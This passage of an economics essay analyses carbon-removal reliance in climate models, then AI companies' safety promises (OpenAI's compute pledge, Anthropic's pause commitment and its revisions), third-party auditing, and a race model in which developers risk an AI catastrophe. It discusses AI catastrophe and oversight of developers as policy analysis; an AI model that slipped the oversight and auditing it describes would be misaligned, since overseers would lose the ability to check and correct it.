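### Why the cheapest plan removes carbon late

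The plans come from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy, land use and climate. A modeller typically sets a carbon budget and has the computer search for the cheapest way to meet it by 2100. Late removal looks cheap partly because modellers expect technology to improve, and partly because they discount future costs, counting them as smaller than the same costs today.

Suppose, with invented figures, that removing a tonne of CO2 costs $550 now and that the cost falls by 2 percent a year. In 50 years it will be $200. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the present cost is

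200 / 1.05^50 = 17.4

or about $17. Better technology has divided the cost by 2.75, and discounting has divided it by another 11.5. If preventing the emission today would cost $50, the cheapest plan is to emit the tonne and remove it in 50 years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, removal has a present cost of $74, and the cheapest plan is to prevent the emission.

Part of the discount is easy to defend. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, they will be 2.7 times as high in 50 years. Economists often assume that a dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, losing $200 would hurt people in 50 years about as much as losing $74 would hurt people today. Going from $74 down to $17 needs another justification, such as today's generation actually investing $17 at 5 percent and leaving the proceeds to pay for the removal. If nobody sets up such a fund, the planner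 is in effect giving the welfare of people 50 years from now a little under a quarter of the weight of its own. That has much the same effect as a cost share (b) of a quarter, even if the planner has no selfish motive and took the rate from financial markets.

The rate matters a great deal in full-sized models too. Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, report that detailed models use rates of about 5 or 6 percent, while surveys of experts suggest 2 or 3. They ran one such model with a carbon budget of 1,000 billion tonnes:

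| | Discount rate of 5% | Discount rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Net removal over the century, as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |
| Year in which removal balances emissions | 2072 | 2079 |

In a least-cost plan, the carbon price rises at roughly the discount rate, because otherwise moving a tonne of cuts or removal to another date would save money. At 5 percent, the price rises about fiftyfold in 80 years. Under the lower discount rate, later generations have about 300 billion fewer tonnes of net removal to do. The plan also reaches net zero seven years later, because its overshoot is smaller and there is less to reverse. An early net-zero date is therefore poor evidence that a plan does much of its emissions cutting early.

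Bednar, Obersteiner and Wagner (2019) point out in *On the financial viability of negative emissions* that cost-minimising models leave out the harm an overshoot does while it lasts. In the invented example, if a tonne in the air does $2 of harm a year, 50 years of harm adds $37 to the present cost of waiting, bringing it to $54. Preventing the emission is then cheaper even at a 5 percent discount rate.

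Many of these models also assume perfect knowledge of future technology. Suppose instead that removal may fail, and that if it does, each tonne left in the air will cause $1,000 of damage in year 50. Leaving aside the yearly harm, a planner who discounts at 5 percent would still wait if removal had more than a 53 percent chance of working, while one who discounts at 2 percent would not wait even if success were certain.

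### A gamble or a life-preserver

Anderson and Peters (2016) brought this reliance on removal to wide attention in *The trouble with negative emissions*. Of the 900 scenarios assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific advisory body on climate, they used the 76 that had enough data to estimate a carbon budget for a likely chance (at least 66 percent) of staying below 2°C. The remaining budget was 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes, and in many of these scenarios the amount removed was about as large. The scenarios assumed that large-scale removal would be technically, economically and socially viable. The energy crops would typically cover one to two times the area of India. At the time, the world had one large BECCS demonstration plant.

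Their main argument is that the two possible outcomes of relying on removal are very unequal. If countries cut emissions less because they expect removal, and it works as modelled, the result is a small, temporary overshoot. If it doesn't work, temperatures could rise towards 4°C, much as people feared before the Paris climate agreement. The worst effects would fall on poor communities that had emitted little. Anderson and Peters therefore call removal an "unjust and high-stakes gamble" and not an insurance policy. They support research and perhaps deployment, but want governments to plan their emissions cuts assuming removal will not work at scale, because doing otherwise would be "a moral hazard par excellence".

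Lackner and colleagues objected in a letter reprinted in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). They saw no evidence that faith in removal had delayed anything. They argued that countries fail to cut emissions because each hopes that others will do it, and that removal may suffer less from this problem because it requires money rather than changes in behaviour. They compared removal to a life-preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even if it may not save them. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal is more like letting someone jump into a torrent by promising a rescue technology that nobody has developed. They also noted that scenarios without removal use considerably less fossil fuel.

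That comparison shows how a least-cost plan changes when removal is available. It doesn't show that any government has burned more coal as a result, so Lackner and colleagues have a point about evidence. Their hope about money is less convincing, because every country benefits when another pays to remove carbon, so each still has a reason to let others pay.

Both sides want carbon removal developed, and later work supports this. Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026) find in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* that every scenario that halts warming uses billions of tonnes of additional removal, because some emissions will continue. In the cost-effective scenarios that meet the Paris goal, emission cuts still account for at least 80 percent of the progress to net zero. The two sides disagree about how much removal to assume when deciding on this year's cuts.

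Bednar and colleagues suggest that removal is better used as a hedge. Countries would cut emissions as though removal will fail but develop it anyway, which gives them the option of using it if the climate turns out to be more sensitive than expected or if some countries break their promises. This is option value in the proper sense. The usual scenarios lack it because reversing the planned overshoot takes all the removal capacity, leaving none for surprises.

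### How much removal has arrived

The world now removes 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, according to Edwards and colleagues, or about 5 percent of what it emits. Forests, soils and other long-established methods account for 99.9 percent of this. Newer methods, including BECCS, remove 2 million tonnes. The scenarios in their comparison aim for 1.5°C, a stricter target than the one Anderson and Peters examined, and already include very ambitious emission cuts:

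| Billion tonnes of CO2 a year | Now | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All removal needed in the scenarios | 2.2 | 2.85 | 3.91 | 8.75 |
| All removal that countries have pledged | 2.2 | 2.54 | 2.66 | 3.60 |
| Newer methods needed in the scenarios | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 3.5 |

Newer methods have been growing by 40 percent a year. At that rate they would remove about 11 million tonnes in 2030, against the 70 million needed. Existing projects and those under construction would provide about 8 million tonnes of capacity by then, and in recent years developers have built a fifth of the capacity they planned. Many of the scenarios that Anderson and Peters criticised had BECCS operating as a mature, large-scale industry as early as 2030, which will almost certainly not happen.

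The astronomers who waited for faster computers could rely on other customers to pay for progress, but carbon removal has few customers. It costs from under $10 to over $1,000 a tonne. Edwards and colleagues stress that developers learn by building, and they will build only if they expect someone to buy. Microsoft has bought 82 percent of the credits for newer methods, and it recently adjusted the pace of its purchases. Only about a third of countries mention these methods in their plans for mid-century. Willingness to pay for a tool is one sign that those waiting for it are doing so in good faith, and most governments have shown little.

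Delaying emission cuts further would increase the amount of carbon dioxide to remove later. *Overshoot*, from the German foreign policy institute SWP, estimates that lowering the global temperature by just 0.1°C would require a net removal of about 220 billion tonnes. At the current rate, removing that much would take a century, and at $200 a tonne it would cost $44 trillion.

### Who is insured, and what is hidden

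Anderson and Peters's use of "moral hazard" is part of a long dispute about geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, which includes carbon removal and proposals to reflect sunlight. Wagner and Merk (2019) write in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* that David Keith introduced "moral hazard" to this debate in 2000. People have since used the term for quite different worries.

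Climate policy fits economists' definition of moral hazard badly, because it is hard to say who is insured, by whom, and what is hidden. If today's emitters are the insured, the insurers must be the people who will pay for removal or suffer without it, and they never agreed to insure anyone. Governments publish their emissions, but the removal in the plan is easy to miss. Anderson and Peters note that modellers usually report net emissions, which unintentionally conceals how much removal they have assumed, and that many policymakers do not realise how much there is. Nobody can observe today whether a government that promises removal in 2070 will pay for it, either.

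Wagner and Merk compare the problem to statins, which might give someone who already exercises too little another excuse not to exercise more. That patient bears the risk of a heart attack instead of passing it to an insurer, so the problem is closer to weak self-control than to moral hazard.

The philosopher Benjamin Hale doubts that calling something a moral hazard proves much. His talk *Moral Hazards and Geoengineering* (2010), which preceded the book chapter *The World that Would Have Been* (2012), goes through 15 arguments that critics make under that name. Some critics fear that people will keep burning fossil fuels, others that countries will leave the work to their neighbours, that companies will profit from pollution, or that humanity will come to think it controls the climate. Hale's working definition of moral hazard is the danger that an insured agent takes more risk, which does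 not require hidden action. In most of the 15 arguments a technology takes the place of the insurer, but it cannot raise premiums or refuse to cover careless customers as an insurer can.

Hale argues that each argument needs a separate reason why the changed behaviour is wrong. An argument about harm depends on a calculation of risk, and removal that worked would answer it. A critic who objects to bad motives or character has to explain why those matter even when nobody gets hurt. Hale's demand is fair, and Anderson and Peters largely meet it. They object that removal may fail and that people who did not choose the risk would suffer, which is a strong objection whether or not it is called moral hazard.

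Lockley and Coffman (2016), in *Distinguishing morale hazard from moral hazard in geoengineering*, draw on the insurance trade to separate moral hazard, which they define as malfeasance, from "morale hazard", which is recklessness or a lack of caution. An oil company that promoted carbon removal to protect its sales, while privately expecting it to fail, would be an example of moral hazard. The public would be protecting the company without knowing what it really believed. A minister who relaxes after seeing an optimistic scenario would be an example of morale hazard, and may have nothing to hide. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because better forecasts might help the minister but would not change the company's behaviour. However, Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, point out that economists' definition of moral hazard already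 covers carelessness.

Duncan McLaren prefers to drop the insurance model. McLaren (2016), in *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management*, discussed the problem for schemes to reflect sunlight, and Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018), in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, extended it to carbon removal. They define mitigation deterrence as the prospect that introducing or merely considering another climate measure will reduce or delay emission cuts. This can happen without an insurer, an insured party or hidden action, and perhaps without anyone making a bad decision. For example, airlines, steelmakers and farmers could each reasonably plan to buy the same future removal, though there would not be enough for all.

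On this account, deterrence is harmful mainly when people overestimate how well removal can substitute for emissions cuts. It can also be harmful when removal works, because burning less coal has other benefits, such as cleaner air. A critic can investigate both possibilities without proving anyone's motives. But because this account doesn't include an insurer, it gives less guidance on who should monitor whom.

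Jebari and colleagues think both terms encourage the mistake they are used to warn about, by suggesting that countries can choose between cutting emissions and removing carbon when they need to do both. They recommend that policymakers compare whole packages of measures. A government that funds removal can also tighten its limits on emissions, whereas an insurer can do little except set the terms of a policy. Their advice about remedies is good, but countries' need for both doesn't determine how much of each they should do. A government can pay for removal and still cut emissions less than it otherwise would have.

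### Costs left to later generations

Monitoring, deductibles and most other remedies for moral hazard require a principal who can act. People who will be born in 2060 cannot negotiate over the plan or check whether anyone is developing carbon removal, and by the time it fails, those who relied on it can no longer be sued. Nor can these future people take fewer precautions now because of a promise, so on a strict view the harm to them is an externality.

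Bednar and colleagues estimate how much governments could collect and spend if they taxed emissions and paid for net removal at the carbon prices in the IPCC's 2°C scenarios. In the median scenario, the tax brings in up to 1.8 percent of world GDP in 2040. By 2070 the policy has become a net expense, and in 2100 governments pay out 3.9 percent of GDP, a larger share than the United States was spending on defence. Polluters could not cover this, because by 2060 emissions would already have fallen to 30 percent of their present level. The figures are rough because the carbon prices depend partly on how the models work, but they show revenue for earlier governments and expenses for later ones.

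Bednar and colleagues therefore call for ways to transfer money from present polluters to future removal. In the invented example, polluters would put $17 into a fund for every tonne they emitted. They would then actually pay the discounted cost, but the fund would have to last 50 years without any government spending it on something else. If it earned 2 percent instead of 5, it would hold only $47 when the removal cost $200. And if removal turned out not to work, even a full fund could not buy it. The argument that later generations will be richer has the same weakness, because their wealth could not buy it either.

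A catastrophe caused by AI could happen much sooner, within the lifetimes of the people who postponed the safety work, so they have more at stake than today's emitters do. But a permanent loss would also fall on everyone who would have lived afterwards. The question of whether someone who bore the whole loss would choose to wait has to count the losses of those future people too, and then no one alive has a share of the loss close to 1. Even executives who expected to die in the catastrophe would bear only a small part of the loss.

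## Two safety promises by AI companies: OpenAI's computing pledge and Anthropic's pause commitment

Unlike people born in 2060, today's staff, investors and governments can try to hold AI companies to their safety promises. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to aligning superintelligence, starting by building an AI system that could do the research. Two months later Anthropic committed to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. By March 2026 OpenAI had closed the team at the centre of its plan, and Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause even if rivals did not. Either company may have acted in good faith, so it helps to treat each promise as a contract and ask what it required the company to do.

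### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI was relying on a future tool, but it also committed resources to building it. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to alignment, and it hoped to solve the core technical challenges in that time.

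Parts of the pledge were measurable. The four years would end in July 2027, and the amount of computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could be checked in its records. But the company gave no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

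These readings differ by a factor of four. If everything OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is counted as 100 units, researchers would have 20 units for each of four years on the most generous reading, or 80 in total. On the others they would have 20 in total, and if most of that came in the fourth year, nobody could have shown a breach before July 2026. Because the base was fixed, the pledge would also shrink relative to the company as it grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20 units would be 2.5 percent of it after three years.

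The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining group of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that its computing budget never came close to 20 percent, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for more. They disagreed about whether the trouble began before or after the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. All spoke anonymously, but Leike had already written under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

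OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. In the summer of 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. The original announcement partly supports a company-wide count, since OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But it also described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. A company-wide count could include that existing work, and so reach 20 percent without any extra research on superintelligence.

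In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI's internal goals were an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, though the company might miss them. The second date is eight months after the end of the original four years. The planned system is also for AI research in general, so it could speed up capabilities work as much as alignment work.

It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the wording allowed so many ways to keep it. There is much stronger evidence that OpenAI did not do what the researchers reasonably expected.

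### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's promise was more precise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous biological materials. Each higher level required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. The company would test a model for the next level's abilities whenever the effective computing power used to train it (which counts better training methods as well as more chips) rose fourfold, and at least every three months. If a model came close to the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

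Anthropic wrote in the policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. However, the company's board could amend the policy at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

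Anthropic later reopened the excuse. In a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The rewrite of February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), went further:

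| | September 2023 | March 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Use equivalent interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete it; pause training of equally strong models until security is adequate | Delay highly capable models in two situations that depend on rivals |
| If rivals are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not delay unless it has a clear lead |
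| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The same | The same |

In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, and it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, and it will delay until it can too. If the race is close and even one competitor is careless, neither commitment applies. About five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, a freedom it would have without any policy.

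In exchange, the company now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that they were safe but did not prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models appeared before the studies ended. Second, federal politics had turned against regulation. Third, Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the highest safeguards alone. According to a report it cited by the research organisation RAND, defending models against the most capable states is not currently possible. Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy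 to meet, but that doing so would have betrayed the policy's purpose. This counts in its favour, because critics would have been less likely to notice a quiet change to the tests.

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) count more than 1,000 signatories in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. One is Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Holmstrom for their work on contracts. The documents plainly show that the pledges were weakened, but "quietly" seems unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The word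 fits the footnote of 2025 better.

### Who relied on the promises, and what they could see

In Holmstrom's account of delegation, a principal relies on an agent whose effort is partly hidden. The clearest principals here were employees. OpenAI's announcement was also a job advertisement, and a researcher who turned down another offer to join the team was relying on the promised computing power. Governments were also part of the intended audience. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government, calls the company's commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to policies of this kind.

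None of this proves that a government gave up a stricter rule because of a company's promise. If no government did, most of the danger to the public is an externality, and only the employees, and perhaps some investors, can complain of moral hazard in the strict sense.

OpenAI's researchers could see any shortfall in their own budget, but they risked losing money by disclosing it. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign an agreement that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company was changing its paperwork. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

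Outsiders learn most of what they know about compliance from the companies themselves. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had fallen short of its own policy in several small ways, including finishing one round of tests three days late. Compliance has also come to depend on judgement, which is a harder problem. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, a threshold that would have triggered further duties, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When there is no pause, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was below the threshold or the company judged it too leniently.

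Breaking or revising the promises seems to have cost the companies little money. OpenAI did lose Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, and at least six other safety researchers around the same time. Nine months after revising its promise, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Nobody knows what investors would have paid if the old promise had still been in force.

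California has since made such promises partly enforceable. Under SB 53, a 2025 law, a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty is trivial compared with $81 billion, and a developer can still revise its framework if it publishes its reasons.

### Why effort moves to the task that others can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, extended the theory of delegation to agents with more than one task. For example, a school can measure its pupils' test scores but not their curiosity. Paying teachers for higher scores gives them a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect everything else, so a bonus can make education worse even though scores rise.

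The model shows how far to hold back. For an agent who does not mind risk, the best reward for each extra unit of the measured task is

reward = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the principal of a unit of the measured task, B₂ is the value of a unit of the unmeasured task, and d is how much of the unmeasured task the agent drops for each extra unit of the measured one. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If the tasks do not compete (d = 0), the principal should pay the full 10. If each extra hour on the measured task takes half an hour from the unmeasured one, the best reward is 6, and if it takes a whole hour, the best reward is 2. If the tasks compete hour for hour and the unmeasured task is worth more than the measured one, the principal should pay no bonus.

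Computing power comes close to that last case, since a chip running a safety experiment cannot serve a customer at the same time. Safety is also harder to measure than sales or benchmark scores. The researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently. Unlike a school, which can abolish a bad bonus, a company's board cannot stop customers from rewarding better products, so it would have to protect the safety budget in some other way.

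One remedy in the theory is to give the hard-to-measure work to separate people. OpenAI tried this by creating a dedicated safety team. But its chips came from a common pool that the company's leadership reallocated every quarter, so safety research still had to compete with product work.

Measuring safety work can also distort it. A company that must devote a fixed share of its computing power to safety may relabel other work or run experiments of little value. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and count computing power, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Anthropic had a similar problem with its three-month testing deadline. It found that teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones, and extended the interval to six months. The longer interval is the right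 response under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, though critics could call it a loosening.

### A promise that stops paying when it falls due

A company can make a promise sincerely and still prefer to break it later. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. But once the houses exist, the best policy is to protect them, and people who foresee this build anyway.

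A pause commitment has the same weakness. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company gains 20 units of benefit by promising to pause, because good researchers want to work there and legislators trust it. There is a one in five chance that its safeguards will fall behind, and it would then lose 60 units by pausing. The expected loss is 12, so the company gains 8 on average by making the promise and intending to keep it.

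When the safeguards do fall behind, the company has already received most of the 20. A pause would now set it back 60, while going ahead would do, say, 25 in damage to its reputation, so it goes ahead. If it can instead amend its policy a few months earlier and explain why, the damage may be only 10. Researchers and legislators who understand this will give little in return for the promise, so even a company with honest intentions loses by being unable to bind itself. Such a company should be willing to put up a forfeit of more than 35, which would make keeping the promise better for the company than breaking it.

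Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic board member who contrasted the new, more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told the crew to ignore him if he begged to be released. Anthropic's board bound the company to its pause commitment in 2023 but kept the power to lift it.

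### The case for revising

Even someone who bore the whole loss from a catastrophe would drop a unilateral pause if it no longer reduced the total danger. Suppose two companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the combined chance 19 percent. If one company pauses and poses no danger while it does, the chance falls to 10 percent, unless the pause makes the other company more dangerous. Anthropic argues that it could, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the careful ones would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. In this example, a pause would increase the total danger only if it nearly doubled the rival's risk, to more than 19 percent. That is possible, but Anthropic has not published an estimate of the effect in its policy.

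Competitive pressure is real. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describe intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. But this pressure was not new, and Anthropic had considered less careful rivals in 2023 and decided that they were no excuse. It later learned that its tests gave unclear answers and that governments were slower to act than it had hoped. Unclear tests are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the commitment to pause alone, since a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous needs to be more cautious.

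Anthropic revised the policy before any pause was due under the higher levels, and it wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Early notice gives people who relied on the old policy time to respond, but a promise is also easiest to escape before it has to be kept.

The company's later conduct somewhat supports the innocent reading. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, though no policy required it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The rise may have had other causes, but it gives no sign that investors punish a short delay. On the same day, Amodei called for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match.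 Such laws would be close to Anthropic's 2023 policy but would bind every company. A company whose only problem was its rivals would want such a law, but a company that expected Congress never to pass one might also call for it, since doing so would carry no risk.

### Telling revision from moral hazard

A company's motives are hard to see from outside, so examining how it words its promise and when it changes it is more useful. A trigger or schedule set in advance leaves the company less room to interpret the promise to suit itself later. An outside judge can decide whether the trigger has occurred. If breaking the promise costs the company money, for example because it has posted collateral, outsiders have less need to trust its intentions.

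| | OpenAI's pledge | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic's policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger or schedule | An end date only | Capability tests at set intervals | Broad thresholds, with delays that depend on rivals |
| Who judges compliance | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside comment on some reports |
| Money forfeited under the promise | None | None | None |

In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company described this as a minor revision, and there may have been a good technical case for it. But a standard relaxed just as a company has to meet it deserves more suspicion than one relaxed years ahead.

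What replaces the old duty also matters, and several of Anthropic's changes made the company more open to scrutiny. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. The policy excludes reviewing organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic and lets reviewers publish their criticisms. These changes are gains, and Holmstrom's result that any extra information about effort can help applies to them. But outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information from the public version, and a bad review does not oblige the company to stop.

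### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could supply some of the missing verification. Companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on September 29, 2026, the same day a presidential order made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

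At OpenAI, an auditor could have read the allocation records and reported how much computing power the Superalignment team received, without any employee risking their shares. Deciding how much of the company's other work counted as safety research would have been harder. At Anthropic, an auditor could check whether the company ran its tests on time and followed its own procedures, but would need considerable expertise to second-guess a judgement that a model was below a threshold.

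The weak point is that the companies hire the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied this problem in an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

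AI auditors will face the same temptation, perhaps more strongly, because so few large developers can hire them. Anthropic's policy warns against reviewers who depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue. A firm that specialised in auditing the six companies would have this problem. In his November 30 essay, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. A government that licensed auditors could withdraw the licence of one that was too lenient, which would give auditors a reason to risk displeasing a client.

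The multitask problem applies to auditors too. Auditors can confirm that a company has a safety team and written controls more easily than they can judge whether these make its models safer, so companies may put their effort into the paperwork. Anthropic's yearly outside review already has this limitation, since it covers procedures and not results.

Of the three signs of a binding promise, the accord has only outside verification, and it is uncertain how independent that verification is. The accord provides for internal teams and auditors but sets no trigger for stopping. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that ignores its auditor forfeits no money under them. Under similar terms, an auditor could have confirmed in 2024 that OpenAI's team was short of chips, but OpenAI could still have refused the team's next request.

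## A race in which the developers would share the catastrophe

If an AI system killed everyone, its developers would die too. Accusing them of moral hazard can therefore seem wrong, since they would share the loss. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the same puzzle by pointing out that if the technology is so dangerous, its makers are not even acting in their own interests.

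Developers who would die in a catastrophe may still risk causing it, partly because their own death is a small part of the total loss. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of someone deciding whether to release the largest model yet, which has a 1 percent chance of destroying humanity. If calling off the project would end this person's career, they would have to value humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as their career to call it off. Many people who care a great deal about humanity would still go ahead, especially if they expected someone else to release a similar model anyway.

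Elon Musk has given the second reason publicly. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him saying in 2025 that AI is "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather take part than watch. But the supplement puts more weight on optimism and on a culture that has grown used to extreme risks. If that is right, much of the problem is bad judgement, and giving developers a larger personal stake would not fix it.

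Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race, the fear of a shared catastrophe may have no effect on the decision to go first, even if no one is selfish about strangers or careless about their own life.

### How the catastrophe cancels

Tan's model has two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the players could also be companies. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of deploying, and π is the probability that the deployment is safe. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. When the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

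leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The follower suffers the catastrophe without having deployed anything. The term with D is in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them to decide whether to lead. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Take I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 1,000. The expected loss from a catastrophe is then 200 for each player, and the size of the prize matters as follows:

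| Question | Condition | The prize must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Is it better to lead than to follow? | πV > I | 12.5 |
| Does deployment pay the leader? | πV > I + (1 − π)D | 262.5 |
| Does deployment benefit the two players together? | πV > I + 2(1 − π)D | 512.5 |

If the prize is 100, the leader expects 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. Both players would get zero if neither deployed. But each expects −200 from following, so each tries to deploy first and take the smaller loss.

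Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". Here it is 250 wide, and it grows with the danger. If D rises to 10,000, the race still starts at 12.5, but deployment pays the leader only above 2,512.5. (The width is the second threshold minus the first. The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which gives the result the wrong sign, but the argument survives the correction.)

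The third threshold counts only the two players' losses. That may be reasonable if the players are governments that represent everyone at risk, but the threshold is far too low if they are companies. If the total loss to humanity were 100,000, of which each company bore 1,000, deployment would be worthwhile for everyone only if the prize exceeded about 25,000.

Tan's result also shows a weakness in testing a plan by asking whether someone who bore the whole loss would choose it. Bearing the loss makes a developer careful only if its own restraint could prevent that loss. Suppose one player would bear the full loss of 2,000 from a failed deployment, no matter who deployed. Its cost share is 1, but it would still race for a prize above 12.5, because it would also lose the 2,000 if its rival's deployment failed.

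### When each developer thinks it is the safer one

A developer has an additional reason to lead if it believes that its rival would be less careful. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and with it the race starts at a prize of

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

Suppose a developer puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 percent and its rival's at 79 percent. If D is 1,000, that one-point difference is worth 10, as much as the cost of deployment. The developer would rather go first even if the prize were worth nothing. D no longer cancels, but it now has the wrong effect, because the more a developer fears a catastrophe, the more eager it is to lead.

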